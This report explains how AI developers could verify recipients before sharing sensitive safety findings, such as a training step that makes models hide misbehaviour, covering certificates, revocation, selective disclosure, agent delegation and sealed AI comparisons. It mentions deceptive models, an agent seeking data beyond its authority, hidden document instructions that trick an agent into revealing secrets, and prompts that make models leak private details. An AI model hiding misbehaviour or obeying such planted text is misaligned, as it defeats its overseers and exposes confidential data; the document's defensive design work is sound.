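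Anthropic looks closely at what applicants do for a living. A security-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with, for example, a recognised accreditation, a recent public credit for discovering a flaw, or full membership of the association that maintains the Traffic Light Protocol. A smaller firm with none of these needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a report or client reference from the past 12 months.

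Someone whose job is testing systems will probably have a use for a model that can attack those systems, so these criteria are a fair test of need for a whole class of work. Anthropic comes closest to testing individual need in its top tier, where applicants have to explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. A could likewise ask B's engineer what she cannot do with only the warning and the new test. If she answers "nothing yet", she does not need the data and settings.

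Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees policy violations. It generally requires members to let it retain data to look for misuse, and it may remove a member that uses its access to serve customers without separate approval. OpenAI bans resale and use by third parties. Individuals lose their OpenAI approval if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a registered hardware key. They must then pass the identity check again.

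OpenAI also withdrew access from some people after it found a technical fault in its own verification process. They had to reapply, with no guarantee of success. At the time, applicants who failed verification could not retry or appeal. OpenAI now gives some of them another attempt, but its support staff still cannot overrule a decision or explain the checks behind it. Any issuer will make some mistakes, so a certificate scheme for safety findings would need a way to correct them quickly, particularly if the person wrongly refused is trying to fix a dangerous model.

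OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor how people in these programmes use a model and switch off their access, but A can do neither once the engineer has read its finding, so it needs stronger evidence before it shares. The companies also issue approvals mainly for their own use. One member published its approval email, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), in which Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on particular accounts for the uses the applicant described. Like a certificate, this approval has a subject and a permitted use, but Anthropic is both the issuer and the relying party, so it does not have to convince anyone else.

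### Government vetting of AI staff

Private vetting may not be good enough for the most dangerous findings. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels as the closest private companies can feasibly get to government security clearances, and leave open whether that would stop the most capable foreign intelligence services. They suggest developers may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. *AI Security Priorities* also calls for vetting suited to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, although its participants did not rate this among the ten most important areas.

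A government can check a candidate against its intelligence on foreign agents, which a private investigator cannot do. The US government already helps choose who may use some models. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI objected to this becoming the long-term default. Anthropic still reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. These are checks on customers, but similar ones could apply to developers' staff.

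Cost is one objection. Thiergart and colleagues' top level requires a permanent vetting operation, continuous monitoring, legal work and specially built secure facilities. A large developer could afford this, but a small one with the same fault in its models probably could not, so A would have no vetted person there to warn. It makes more sense to require such vetting only for the few findings that justify the expense.

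Vetting also intrudes on people's privacy. Even a basic identity check can create lasting records. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* noted that Anthropic's checks may produce and store a template of the user's face, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. Deeper vetting adds interviews with acquaintances, monitoring at work and restrictions on later jobs. A certificate can limit the intrusion by giving A only the result it needs, such as confirmation that the engineer passed a criminal-records check, without details such as where she lived in 2014.

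The most serious objection is probably exclusion. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, who might find a government clearance difficult or impossible to get even when no export rule stops them from reading a finding. Existing programmes already exclude some people. Independent researchers can't apply for the higher tiers at either company, and Daybreak is not available in every region. In October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warned that the company might refuse organisations in places where they could be forced to hand over their access, and would be more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Each of these rules has a sensible purpose, but together they could exclude many honest people.

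Exclusion can also distort competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that selective access gives AI companies a new kind of power by letting them help decide which defenders get the best tools. If A did all the vetting itself, it would have similar power over B and could turn down a rival's engineer on a pretext. An independent issuer would make such refusals harder.

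### Independent verification organisations as issuers

One candidate for that job is a new kind of body, the independent verification organisation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a licensed group of experts that impartially assesses whether an AI system meets particular criteria.

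Several US states have passed laws on such bodies or on outside audits. In September 2026, California created a scheme that lets a state agency designate them, although developers do not have to use one. Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five. Illinois will require large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months.

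Lawmakers designed these bodies to assess AI systems, not people who want to read another company's findings, but the bodies could still be useful issuers. A verifier already examining B's models could confirm that B uses the training step in A's warning and that the engineer works on the affected models. A would then have more than B's word for this, without B having to open its records to a competitor.

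Kalkar and colleagues argue that a verifier's conclusions should apply only to the system and conditions it examined, and that they go out of date as systems change. By the same reasoning, a certificate based on an October check of B's research network should not cover a network that B built in December. Kalkar and colleagues also warn of conflicts of interest when developers commission and pay their own evaluators. A verifier that depends on B's fees might be almost as willing as B's manager to vouch for B. A verifier that certified many developers would also learn a great deal about how each of them trains its models, so A and B would both have to trust it with their secrets.

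Official designation could help the outside evaluator more than it helps B's engineer, since the evaluator has no large employer to vouch for her. To qualify in California, her organisation would have to demonstrate its expertise, its independence and documented methods. A could rely on the designation for much of what it wants to know about her, but would still need evidence of her current task. The obvious source is the client whose models she is testing, but that client may be another competitor that wants A's test for itself.

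### A certificate for B's engineer

Suppose A has sent B its warning about the training step, and B's engineer now asks for the new test. B could issue a certificate like this one, in which the names and dates are invented.

| Field | Entry | Who attests to it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Developer B, which answers for the whole certificate | Tomas Reiter, head of security |
| Subject | Ruth Halvorsen, staff number 20817; B saw her passport on 3 March 2025 | B's personnel department |
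| Role | Safety engineer on the team that tests models before release | B's personnel department, 7 December 2026 |
| Vetting | Criminal-records, employment and reference checks, completed 21 February 2025; none since | Outside screening company |
| Storage | B's restricted research network, which an audit covered up to 30 September 2026 | Outside auditor |
| AI tools | One coding agent, which runs inside that network and keeps no data afterwards | B's security team |
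| Contract | Confidentiality agreement between A and B; personal undertaking by Halvorsen, 7 December 2026 | A, B and Halvorsen |
| Duties to disclose | B must report certain incidents to regulators, and will tell A first where the law allows | B's lawyer |
| Conflicts declared | Works for a competitor of A; owns shares in B; has no role in pricing, launches or product planning | Halvorsen; B's lawyer checked |
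| Task | Find out by 18 December whether two of B's models, both trained with the step in A's warning, hide misbehaviour | Her manager |
| Material requested | A's new test, but not its data and settings | Her manager |
| Why the warning is not enough | B's ordinary tests found nothing, and A has warned that such tests miss the fault | Her manager |
| Permitted use | Testing and repairing B's models; no training on A's examples and no product planning | Halvorsen and her manager |
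| Onward sharing | None, though she may tell colleagues whether the models passed | Halvorsen and her manager |
| Dates | Issued 7 December 2026; expires 21 December 2026 | B |
| Changes | B will tell A within one working day if she leaves or changes team | Her manager |
| Signatures | Her manager and B's lawyer | Both, by name |
| Not certified | That Halvorsen needs A's test, which is for A to decide | – |

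B could truthfully give its product strategist the same entries for vetting and storage, but it could not write that he has no role in product planning or that he is testing two models for hidden misbehaviour. If his manager wrote that he needed the test to plan a launch, A could easily decide not to share it.

The certificate also gives A information about B. From the task entry, A learns that B has used the same training step on two models and does not yet know whether they are safe. Competitors could exploit that, as could journalists or attackers who got hold of the certificate. B will therefore want A to keep the certificate confidential, and should leave out anything A does not need for its decision, such as the models' names and release dates.

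## How is a certificate checked?

The certificate that B wrote for its safety engineer, Ruth Halvorsen, ends with the names of her manager and B's lawyer. In an ordinary document, A could not tell whether they had signed it or B's product strategist had typed their names. A digital signature lets A verify that they signed. A few further checks protect A against certificates that are genuine but stolen, reused or out of date.

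### How a digital signature works

To sign documents digitally, B needs two related numbers, a private key and a public key. B keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures, but not to make new ones.

B's software first turns the certificate into a *hash*, a number that almost certainly changes if even one letter of the certificate changes. The software then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.

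An older method called RSA is simple enough to show with small numbers. Suppose B's public key is the pair 3 and 33, its private key is 7, and the certificate's hash is 4. To sign, B raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, A raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, then divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If the strategist altered the certificate and its hash became 5, A's calculation would still give 4, so A would know something was wrong. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out this private key, so real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody is known to be able to factor in a useful time.

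Digital credentials need one extra step. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software first removes differences that don't affect the meaning, such as extra spaces or the order of the fields. Without this step, harmless reformatting would make a genuine signature fail.

A successful check shows that someone with B's private key signed exactly this text. A still has to know that the public key belongs to B. A forger could send a false key and a false certificate in the same email, so A should get the key separately, for instance when the two companies sign their confidentiality agreement.

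### Checking Halvorsen's certificate

A's software can check the sample certificate only if the certificate also contains Halvorsen's own public key, A's name as the intended audience, and the address where B lists the certificates it has revoked. Her private key stays on a small hardware device. When she applies on 8 December, A follows these steps.

| What A does | What it guards against |
|---|---|
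| Sends her a *challenge*, a long random number it has never used before | Replay: someone recorded her answer to an earlier request and sends it again |
| Checks that she has signed the challenge with the private key that matches her certificate | Theft: someone copied the certificate from her email but does not have her device |
| Checks B's signature on the certificate | Forgery: the strategist replaced her name and key with his own |
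| Checks that the date falls between 7 and 21 December | An old certificate: she applies again in January, after the task has ended |
| Checks whether B has revoked the certificate | Stale status: she has already moved to another team |
| Checks that her signed answer names A as its audience | Relay: another company she applied to passes A's challenge to her and her answer back to A |
| Compares her request with the stated purpose | Overreach: she asks for the data and settings with a certificate that covers only the test |
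| Applies its access policy | A genuine certificate that isn't good enough, such as one with a three-year-old audit |
| Records the decision | A later dispute about who received what, and why |

The order of the checks matters little as long as A sends nothing until all of them have succeeded. However, A must decide in advance whether to require proof that the applicant holds the private key. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell point out in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* that if a verifier checks this proof only when an applicant includes it, someone using a stolen certificate can leave it out.

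A writes an access policy with rules for each kind of finding. For the new test, the policy might require a role in training or testing models, an audit from the past six months, vetting from the past two years, and no role in product planning. Halvorsen meets all of these requirements. Software can safely reject applicants who fail such rules, but it should not approve the rest, because a member of A's staff still has to judge whether the test would help each of them.

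The record should name that person and give the reason, since A may need the record to claim an antitrust exemption or protect a trade secret. But the record will also contain information about B's models. Fett and colleagues recommend that verifiers store only the result of a check where possible, unless they need to keep more for a purpose such as a legal audit. A probably has such a need, so it could keep an encrypted copy of the certificate until a dispute is unlikely, then delete it.

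### Revocation

Revocation is probably the least reliable part of the check. Websites also use certificates, to prove to browsers that they are genuine, and the issuers of those certificates have struggled with revocation for decades. Under one approach, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser checked with the issuer in real time whether a certificate was still valid. The security publisher Feisty Duck concluded that in 25 years nobody had got it to work properly. Browsers usually carried on if no answer came, so an attacker could defeat the check by blocking the answer. According to heise online's *Let's Encrypt*, people could in practice keep using certificates with stolen keys until the certificates expired.

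Live queries also let the issuer see which sites people were visiting. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, stopped answering them partly for this reason. It noted that the law could compel even an issuer that kept no such records to start collecting them. It now offers certificates that last only six days and contain no revocation address.

Short lifetimes would work well for A too. If revocation fails completely and Halvorsen changes team at a random moment during her certificate's two-week lifetime, the certificate will be wrong for a week on average before it expires. With a six-day certificate, the average would be three days.

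B should still publish revocations, and can now do so while revealing less. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele) describes a long row of zeros and ones in which each certificate has its own position. To revoke Halvorsen's certificate, B changes the digit at its position. A downloads the whole row, so B cannot tell which certificate A is checking. This hardly matters for Halvorsen, because B already knows that she is applying to A, but it matters more for the outside evaluator, whose issuer could otherwise learn which developers she approaches and when. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) specifies a similar list and was awaiting publication as an internet standard in November.

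A should check the list again just before it sends the file, and wait if the list is missing or several days old. The list is accurate only if someone at B updates it, so the certificate still needs an early expiry date.

### Who decides which issuers to trust?

The World Wide Web Consortium made version 2.0 of its Verifiable Credentials model a standard in May 2025. Under this model, Halvorsen can present credentials from several issuers together to A, the verifier. The company that screened her and the auditor who checked B's network could each sign their own statement, so A would not have to take B's word for the screening or the network check. An issuer can also record its evidence, for example that it saw a passport in person.

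The standard leaves the choice of issuers to each verifier. Sporny and colleagues mention several ways to choose, including reputation, shared membership of a community, and lists maintained by others. They contrast this model with the one for websites, where a browser that trusts one authority may also accept issuers approved by that authority. Under Verifiable Credentials, A can trust B's personnel department to state Halvorsen's role without also trusting every auditor that B approves.

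Developers would therefore have to agree on whose signature counts for which fact and on what words such as "vetted" mean. Agreeing separately with every other company soon becomes laborious, since the number of pairs rises from 15 with six companies to 1,225 with 50.

A shared list of issuers would avoid most of this work. *Verifiable Credentials for Recognition v0.9* (Johnson Jeyakumar, Chadwick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for signed lists of issuers and what each may certify, which any organisation can publish. For instance, the Frontier Model Forum could list acceptable auditors, California could list its designated verification organisations, and A could use either list, both or neither.

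Johnson Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that a list containing fraudulent issuers could do a lot of damage if people accepted it because others had. They also describe their format as experimental and unfit for real use, although the consortium has since begun work on a standard for the same purpose. Senders will have the most say over these lists because they hold the findings that others want. That is reasonable up to a point, but if a few large developers controlled the only list, they could exclude a small rival by refusing to recognise any issuer it could afford.

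### Revealing only some fields

Different people at A need different parts of Halvorsen's certificate. Whoever judges her application needs nearly the whole certificate. The administrator who sets up her download needs only her public key, the name of the file and the expiry date, and has no reason to learn that two of B's models may be faulty.

SD-JWT, a format that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in November 2025, allows this kind of *selective disclosure*. B replaces each field that Halvorsen may want to hide with a hash:

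hash = H(salt, field name, field value)

Here H is a standard hashing method and the *salt* is a random number that B chooses separately for each field. B signs the list of hashes and gives Halvorsen the original fields and their salts. To reveal her role, she sends A the salt, name and value of that field. A hashes them and looks for the result in the signed list. If she changed "engineer" to "director", the hash would not be in the list.

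Without the salt, the administrator could hash every plausible job title until one matched. Fett and colleagues recommend a salt of at least 128 random bits, which would leave about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts to try with each title.

The same feature could help an applicant hide something that A needs to know, such as a conflict of interest. A should therefore list the fields it requires and reject any application that leaves one out. The expiry date, the audience and the holder's key should always be visible. The number of hashes can also reveal information. If B included a field for conflicts only when an employee had one, an extra hash would reveal that she had a conflict, so Fett and colleagues recommend adding decoy hashes.

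SD-JWT doesn't make anyone anonymous. Halvorsen's certificate carries the same signature wherever she uses it, so two developers who compared records could tell they had seen the same certificate, even if she had hidden her name from both. B could give her a separate certificate for each developer, but B would still recognise each certificate.

### Anonymous credentials

Anonymous credentials remove this link as well. The holder's software sends the verifier a *zero-knowledge proof* instead of the issuer's signature. The proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The cryptographer Stefano Tessaro gives the example of someone who proves that she is over 18 without disclosing her name or date of birth.

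BBS signatures are a leading method for this. They are named after Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, the cryptographers who described the underlying scheme in 2004. Suppose the Frontier Model Forum issued BBS credentials to safety staff at all its members. Halvorsen could prove to A that she held one listing her role as model testing, without revealing her name or employer. If she came back the next day, her new proof would look unrelated to the first.

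According to Tessaro, general-purpose proof systems such as Google's Longfellow work with any credential format but are slower and more complex than BBS. BBS is not quite ready for wide use. Alkhraishi and colleagues describe the consortium's BBS specification as technically complete, but it can't become a standard until the IETF finishes the signature scheme.

Anonymity suits A less well than it suits a website that sells alcohol, because A has a continuing interest in whoever reads its finding, while the website has no further interest in the buyer. If the finding leaked, A could not sue an unknown reader, refuse to share with her again, or match a marked copy to her name. Nor could it limit B to three readers, since three people and one person applying three times would look the same. A would also struggle to judge Halvorsen's need while keeping her anonymous, because the details that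 show why she needs the test, such as her task and her models, would probably identify her.

As one compromise, *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) proposes an extension for verifiers that need to recognise a returning holder. A could count Halvorsen's requests without other developers being able to track her from one company to the next. The 2004 scheme offered another compromise, a *group signature*, in which any member can sign anonymously for the group but a manager can later identify the signer. As manager, the Forum could reveal Halvorsen's name only after a leak. A could then hold her to account, provided A could show which copy had leaked and trusted the Forum to cooperate.

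This would be a decent arrangement for a general warning, which A might send to hundreds of people. A should insist on knowing the reader's name from the start if it is sharing the test, and certainly if it is sharing instructions for making a deceptive model.

### Remote attestation

Halvorsen's certificate describes B's research network as an auditor found it on 30 September. By December, somebody may have installed new software on it. *Remote attestation* lets a computer give A more recent evidence of what software it is running.

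The method usually depends on a security chip. As the computer starts, the chip records a hash of each piece of software that loads. It then signs those hashes, together with a fresh challenge, using a key whose authenticity ultimately depends on the manufacturer. A verifier compares the hashes with those of approved software and passes the result to the relying party. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* gives the example of a healthcare system that sends patient records to another system only after confirming that the other is in a good state. A could do the same and encrypt the test so that only a computer that had passed the check could open it.

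A would then know that the file was going to a machine with the expected software, rather than to Halvorsen's laptop. A would not know whether that software had a security flaw or who was using the machine. Attestation also cannot prevent leaks of photographed documents, like Teixeira's.

B also has to let someone see enough of its software to decide which hashes to approve. B may not want a competitor to do this, but its auditor could. Finally, A has to trust the chip. Researchers have extracted secret keys from security hardware, and B has physical access to its own machines. Attestation therefore protects better against carelessness at B, or an outsider tampering with its software, than against a determined effort by B to cheat.

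### When an AI agent makes the request

Halvorsen might never open the test herself, because she could tell B's coding agent to request it from A, run it on both models and report the results.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that A should be able to verify in that case that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the agent has permission for the specific action. In this design, Halvorsen gives the agent a signed credential that names both of them and lists what the agent may do. The design extends protocols that people already use to let an app read their calendar.

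A valid credential of this kind is still not enough. Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, argues that neither identifying an agent nor confirming its delegation establishes that a particular request is authorised. Suppose the agent gets an error when it runs the test, and asks A for the data and settings to find out why. A should refuse, even though the agent and its credential are genuine. A must check every request against both the agent's permissions and Halvorsen's own certificate, so that the agent never receives anything she couldn't.

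Halvorsen could also write the limits into the agent's instructions, but South and colleagues warn that such limits fail in various ways. Having other software enforce them is safer. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes several designs. In one, an agent uses a token that it can restrict further but not widen, so if it hands part of the job to a second agent, the second can't have broader authority than the first. In another, MiniScope, an intermediary holds the credentials and makes requests on the agent's behalf. An attacker who hid malicious instructions in a document could not trick the agent into revealing the credentials, but might still get it to reveal the test.

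Withdrawing an agent's authority is harder when several people share the agent. The survey describes a system called VERA, which treats each delegation as a link in a network and lets an agent keep its access as long as one independent chain of authority remains valid. If Halvorsen and a colleague had both authorised the agent to use A's test, the agent would keep its access after she changed team. This is convenient for ordinary work, but the agent could still have notes from her task while it worked for someone else. For sensitive findings, B should probably give each person a separate agent and erase its memory when the task ends.

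*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking agents against the same organisational record that governs human staff. The system checks current status each time someone relies on the agent's authority, then issues a single-use credential. If B removed Halvorsen from the record, her agent's next request would fail too.

B's agent should also check that it is dealing with A. South and colleagues describe a malicious agent that poses as a hospital to send an insurer fraudulent claims. Someone posing as A could collect certificates from B and learn from them which models B was worried about.

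A should also ask where the agent runs. If the agent used a model on a third developer's servers, it would send A's test to that company, regardless of what Halvorsen's credentials permitted. The sample certificate avoids this by specifying an agent that runs inside B's restricted network and keeps no data.

### Is this better than a phone call?

If one of A's researchers has worked with Halvorsen's manager for years, a phone call could replace much of this process. The researcher would recognise the manager's voice and could ask what Halvorsen is working on and what she has already tried. The answers would be a better test of need than any signature. Because software can now imitate voices convincingly, the researcher should call the manager on a number A already has rather than trust an incoming call.

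The call works less well for facts the manager doesn't know, such as whether the last audit covered the right network. It also leaves little evidence unless someone writes it down. Its greatest disadvantage is that it favours people with friends at A.

Whether a shared certificate system saves work depends mainly on how often companies share findings. As an invented example, suppose six developers each send findings to three people at each of the other five. Checking a recipient by phone, including her role, storage and contract, takes two hours of staff time, while checking a certificate takes 15 minutes. Judging whether she needs the findings takes the same time either way. The shared system takes 3,000 hours to build and 600 hours a year to run, so it saves work only if companies share often enough for the faster checks to make up for those hours.

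| Findings each company shares | Checks a year | Hours saved a year, after running costs | Time to recover the building cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a quarter | 360 | 30 | 100 years |
| One a month | 1,080 | 1,290 | About 2 years and 4 months |
| One a week | 4,680 | 7,590 | Under 5 months |

If there are only a few findings a year and the people involved know one another, A should check by phone and ask for a signed document afterwards. Digital signatures and hardware keys are cheap, and large developers already use them. The full system, with shared lists of issuers, revocation lists and attestation, makes sense for dozens of organisations or for frequent, similar findings such as jailbreaks. It also makes sense once agents send many of the requests, because nobody can phone a colleague about each one.

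For the most dangerous findings, A should do both, even if it rarely shares them. A thief with Halvorsen's hardware key could pass the cryptographic checks, but would probably be caught when A rang her manager.

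## Can relevance be tested without revealing the finding?

Ruth Halvorsen could explain on her certificate why she needed A's new test, because A had already told B which training step to worry about. But suppose A hasn't sent that warning yet and thinks even the name of the step is too sensitive to share with a company that doesn't use it. Halvorsen can't show that she needs a finding she has never heard of. A can't ask whether B uses the step without giving away the main point of the warning. If B answered honestly, it would also be telling a competitor how it trains its models.

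A can partly solve this problem by revealing the finding in stages, asking an intermediary to judge its relevance, comparing lists with B using cryptography, or letting a sealed computer read both companies' documents and report only a verdict.

### Arrow's paradox

The economist Arrow described a version of this problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth to them until they have seen it, but by then they have it for free, so the seller has no reason to show it first. Arrow thought legal rights over the information would help but could only partly protect it, because people reveal information by using it and take it with them when they change jobs.

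Arrow suggested that a buyer might fall back on the average past value of similar information. If one in five of A's earlier warnings had applied to B's models, B could assume a 20% chance that the next one would. But he pointed out that this works badly when the same information is worth different amounts to different people. The average doesn't show whether Halvorsen needs this finding, or whether she needs it more than B's product strategist does.

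A wants evidence of need rather than money, but it faces the same difficulty. One important difference is that some recipients could use A's finding to do harm. This makes it wrong to follow the policy Arrow thought efficient for information that already exists, which is to give it to everyone for no more than the cost of sending it.

### Revealing the finding in stages

The simplest approach is to tell B a little, see how it responds, and then decide whether to tell it more.

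| Stage | What A tells B | What A asks for first |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A has found a serious fault in a training method that other developers may use | The name of someone at B who can receive it |
| General description | Which training step is at fault, and that it makes models hide misbehaviour | Halvorsen's role, and a signed confidentiality agreement |
| Full detail | The new test, then the data and settings if she still needs them | Evidence that B uses the step, and later the result of the test |

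The second stage is the awkward one, though A could make it safer by naming 16 common training steps and telling B that one of them is at fault. Someone who wanted to build a deceptive model would have only a one in 16 chance of guessing which step it was. But if B replied that it used 12 of the 16, A would learn a good deal about B's methods and still could not be sure that B had the problem unless B listed those 12. B might also waste weeks checking harmless steps.

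Partial descriptions can mislead an honest recipient too. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how inventors can safely show their ideas to investors, gives the example of a buyer who learns that a product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little petrol. The buyer assumes it is a forklift, pays, and receives an elephant. The description was true, but the buyer hadn't thought to ask about the elephant's need for 40 gallons of water a day. Halvorsen might similarly hear that some models hide misbehaviour, assume that B's ordinary tests would catch it, and not ask for more. A should therefore include in the general description anything that would stop a reasonable engineer from dismissing the finding, such as that ordinary tests miss the fault.

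Staged disclosure needs no special technology, and A can stop at any point. But each stage takes time, so if B is about to release a model, A may have to skip straight to the test.

### A trusted intermediary

A and B could instead both confide in an expert intermediary. A would share its finding, B would describe how it trains its models, and the intermediary would decide whether the finding applied to B. Unlike a questionnaire, an expert can recognise the same training step under two different names and ask follow-up questions.

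The intermediary could be the Forum or an independent verification organisation. Arrow saw a strong case for centralised decisions when buyers can't judge information in advance. There is also some demand for such an institution. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked dedicated, trusted systems for sharing incidents and threat information second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among the areas they considered.

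A has to choose what the intermediary reports back. If the intermediary tells A that B needs the warning, A learns that B uses the training step. If it passes the warning to B without telling A, B's use of the step stays secret, but A loses control over who reads its finding. A reasonable compromise is for A to set the conditions in advance, including the number of readers, and for the intermediary to keep a sealed record that A can open only if the finding leaks.

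The main drawback is that the intermediary would hold every developer's secrets, so a single thief or dishonest employee could do more damage there than at any one company. Its experts would also need to understand the newest training methods, and most people who understand them already work for A, B or their competitors.

### Comparing lists privately

Cryptography can replace the intermediary for checking whether two lists have anything in common. *Private set intersection* lets two parties find the items their lists share without revealing the rest.

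Suppose the fault appears only when the training step uses one of two public datasets, Cedar and Birch. B has used Birch and Maple. A and B give each dataset a public number: 2 for Cedar, 5 for Birch and 7 for Maple. A chooses 3 as its secret power and B chooses 7. Each can disguise a dataset's number by raising it to its secret power, dividing the result by 101 and keeping the remainder.

| Dataset | On whose list | Public number | Disguised by A | Disguised by B | Disguised by both |
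|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A's | 2 | 8 | – | 89 |
| Birch | Both | 5 | 24 | 52 | 16 |
| Maple | B's | 7 | – | 90 | 83 |

1. A sends B its disguised numbers, 8 and 24.
2. B disguises them again, which gives 89 and 16, and returns them in a random order. It also sends its own disguised numbers, 52 and 90.
3. A disguises B's numbers again and gets 16 and 83.
4. A sees that 16 is on both lists, so the two companies have one dataset in common.

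This works because the order of the powers doesn't matter. Raising 5 to the power 3 and then 7 gives the same remainder as raising it to 7 and then 3. Since B shuffled the numbers, A learns that one of its two datasets matches, but not which one. B learns only that A's list has two items. With numbers this small, B could find A's secret by trying every power, so real systems use far larger ones.

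Sending B ordinary hashes of the dataset names would be unsafe, because anyone can guess the names. If there are a million public datasets, B can hash all their names on an ordinary computer in about a second and see which ones match. A salt, the random number that protects the fields of Halvorsen's certificate, wouldn't help, because A and B would need the same salt for their hashes to match, and B could include it in its guesses. In the example above, B can't test a guess without knowing A's secret power.

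Private set intersection does not stop either side from lying about its list. If A listed only Birch, it would learn from a match that B had used Birch. If B received the result instead, it could list every public dataset and discover both of A's datasets. The companies could reduce this risk by setting minimum and maximum list lengths, limiting the number of comparisons, and having an auditor sign each list beforehand.

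The larger problem is that most safety findings are not lists of names. Ordinary private set intersection finds identical items, and some versions tolerate spelling mistakes, but it can't match by meaning. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) explains this limitation with the example of two banks that have lists of suspicious accounts. One bank describes a customer making deposits under $10,000, and the other describes an account that splits deposits to stay below a threshold. These are probably the same kind of crime, but an exact comparison finds no match.

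A and B probably have different internal names for the same training step, so exact matching would often miss the overlap. A missed match is dangerous because B may take it as evidence that its models are safe. Jailbreaks pose a similar problem because an attacker can often change a few words without weakening the attack. Exact matching works best for things with fixed identifiers, such as datasets, software versions and the accounts of suspected copiers.

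### Asking a sealed AI model

An AI model can compare descriptions by meaning, so it could replace the human expert. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose running one in a sealed environment. The two sides agree beforehand on the model, the exact prompt, what each may submit and what the model may output. In one of their examples, research groups that may be working on the same question submit lists of their projects, and the only possible output is whether they are competing.

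A could submit its finding and B a description of its training process, with a prompt asking whether the finding applied to any of B's models. The model would answer yes or no. Shumailov and colleagues list three requirements for trusting the arrangement:

- The model keeps nothing from one use to the next.
- The environment strictly controls what goes in and out, and both sides can verify this.
- The model is honest and competent enough for the task.

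They acknowledge that developers could only partially meet each of these at the time. They suggest having a neutral host run the machine. Remote attestation can show A and B what software the machine is running, but full checking requires the host to disclose the code and the model, which in practice means using an open model. The guarantees are also weaker than cryptographic ones, because nobody can prove that a language model will interpret a prompt correctly.

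Shumailov and colleagues' own small experiment was discouraging. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points and asked it whether a proposed colouring ever gave two connected points the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time. When it approved a colouring, it was right 83% of the time, but it approved only 14% of the valid ones. A judge that made the same errors about A's finding would miss most of the companies that needed it. But Gemini 1.5 Flash is long outdated, and an ordinary program is better suited to this kind of puzzle. The researchers noticed that the model wrote correct code for checking a colouring more often than it checked one correctly itself.

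Duddu and He have since built a prototype using a processor and a graphics chip that keep data encrypted or isolated from the rest of the machine. In the test closest to A and B's problem, each party submitted a private set of short Wikipedia summaries, and the model had to name the categories that all the sets shared. Duddu and He tried three small open models and scored them from 0 to 1, with lower scores for missing categories or naming wrong ones.

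| Model | Score without protection | Score with protection | Outputs that leaked under attack, without protection | Outputs that leaked under attack, with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 100% | 2% |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.78 | 0.64 | 99% | 4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 49% | 3% |

The leaks happened even though the hardware was working properly. An attacker wrote prompts that made the model repeat private details in its answer. The protection combined extra training to resist such prompts, a second model to look for leaks, and a rewriting step to remove them. It greatly reduced leaks but made one of the models somewhat less accurate.

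A should be careful about relying on the low leak rates, because the researchers counted a leak only when the output revealed a name, place, date, email address or phone number that their software had marked as sensitive. The settings of a training run would not have counted. The models also scored about two thirds, which means they often got a category wrong or missed one. Larger models would probably do better, but for now, if the answer is "no", A should ask an expert rather than assume that B is safe.

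Restricting the output to yes or no prevents most of these leaks, since the model can't repeat a secret in one word. But if B could change its description and ask again, 20 answers would be enough to distinguish about a million possibilities, and B could work out which training step A had in mind. The host should therefore limit the number of attempts. It should also make every answer take the same time, because Duddu and He warn that the time a model takes can reveal how much it wrote.

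Cryptography alone could in principle run the model without anyone having to trust the hardware. But Duddu and He cite a system that takes about five minutes to produce each *token* (a word or part of a word) with a fairly small model.

### Sealed negotiations

*NDAI Agreements* (from "NDA", a non-disclosure agreement, and "AI") applies the same kind of hardware directly to Arrow's paradox. The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into a sealed environment, where the inventor's agent reveals the invention and the two agents negotiate a price. If they agree, the environment releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor; otherwise, it deletes everything.

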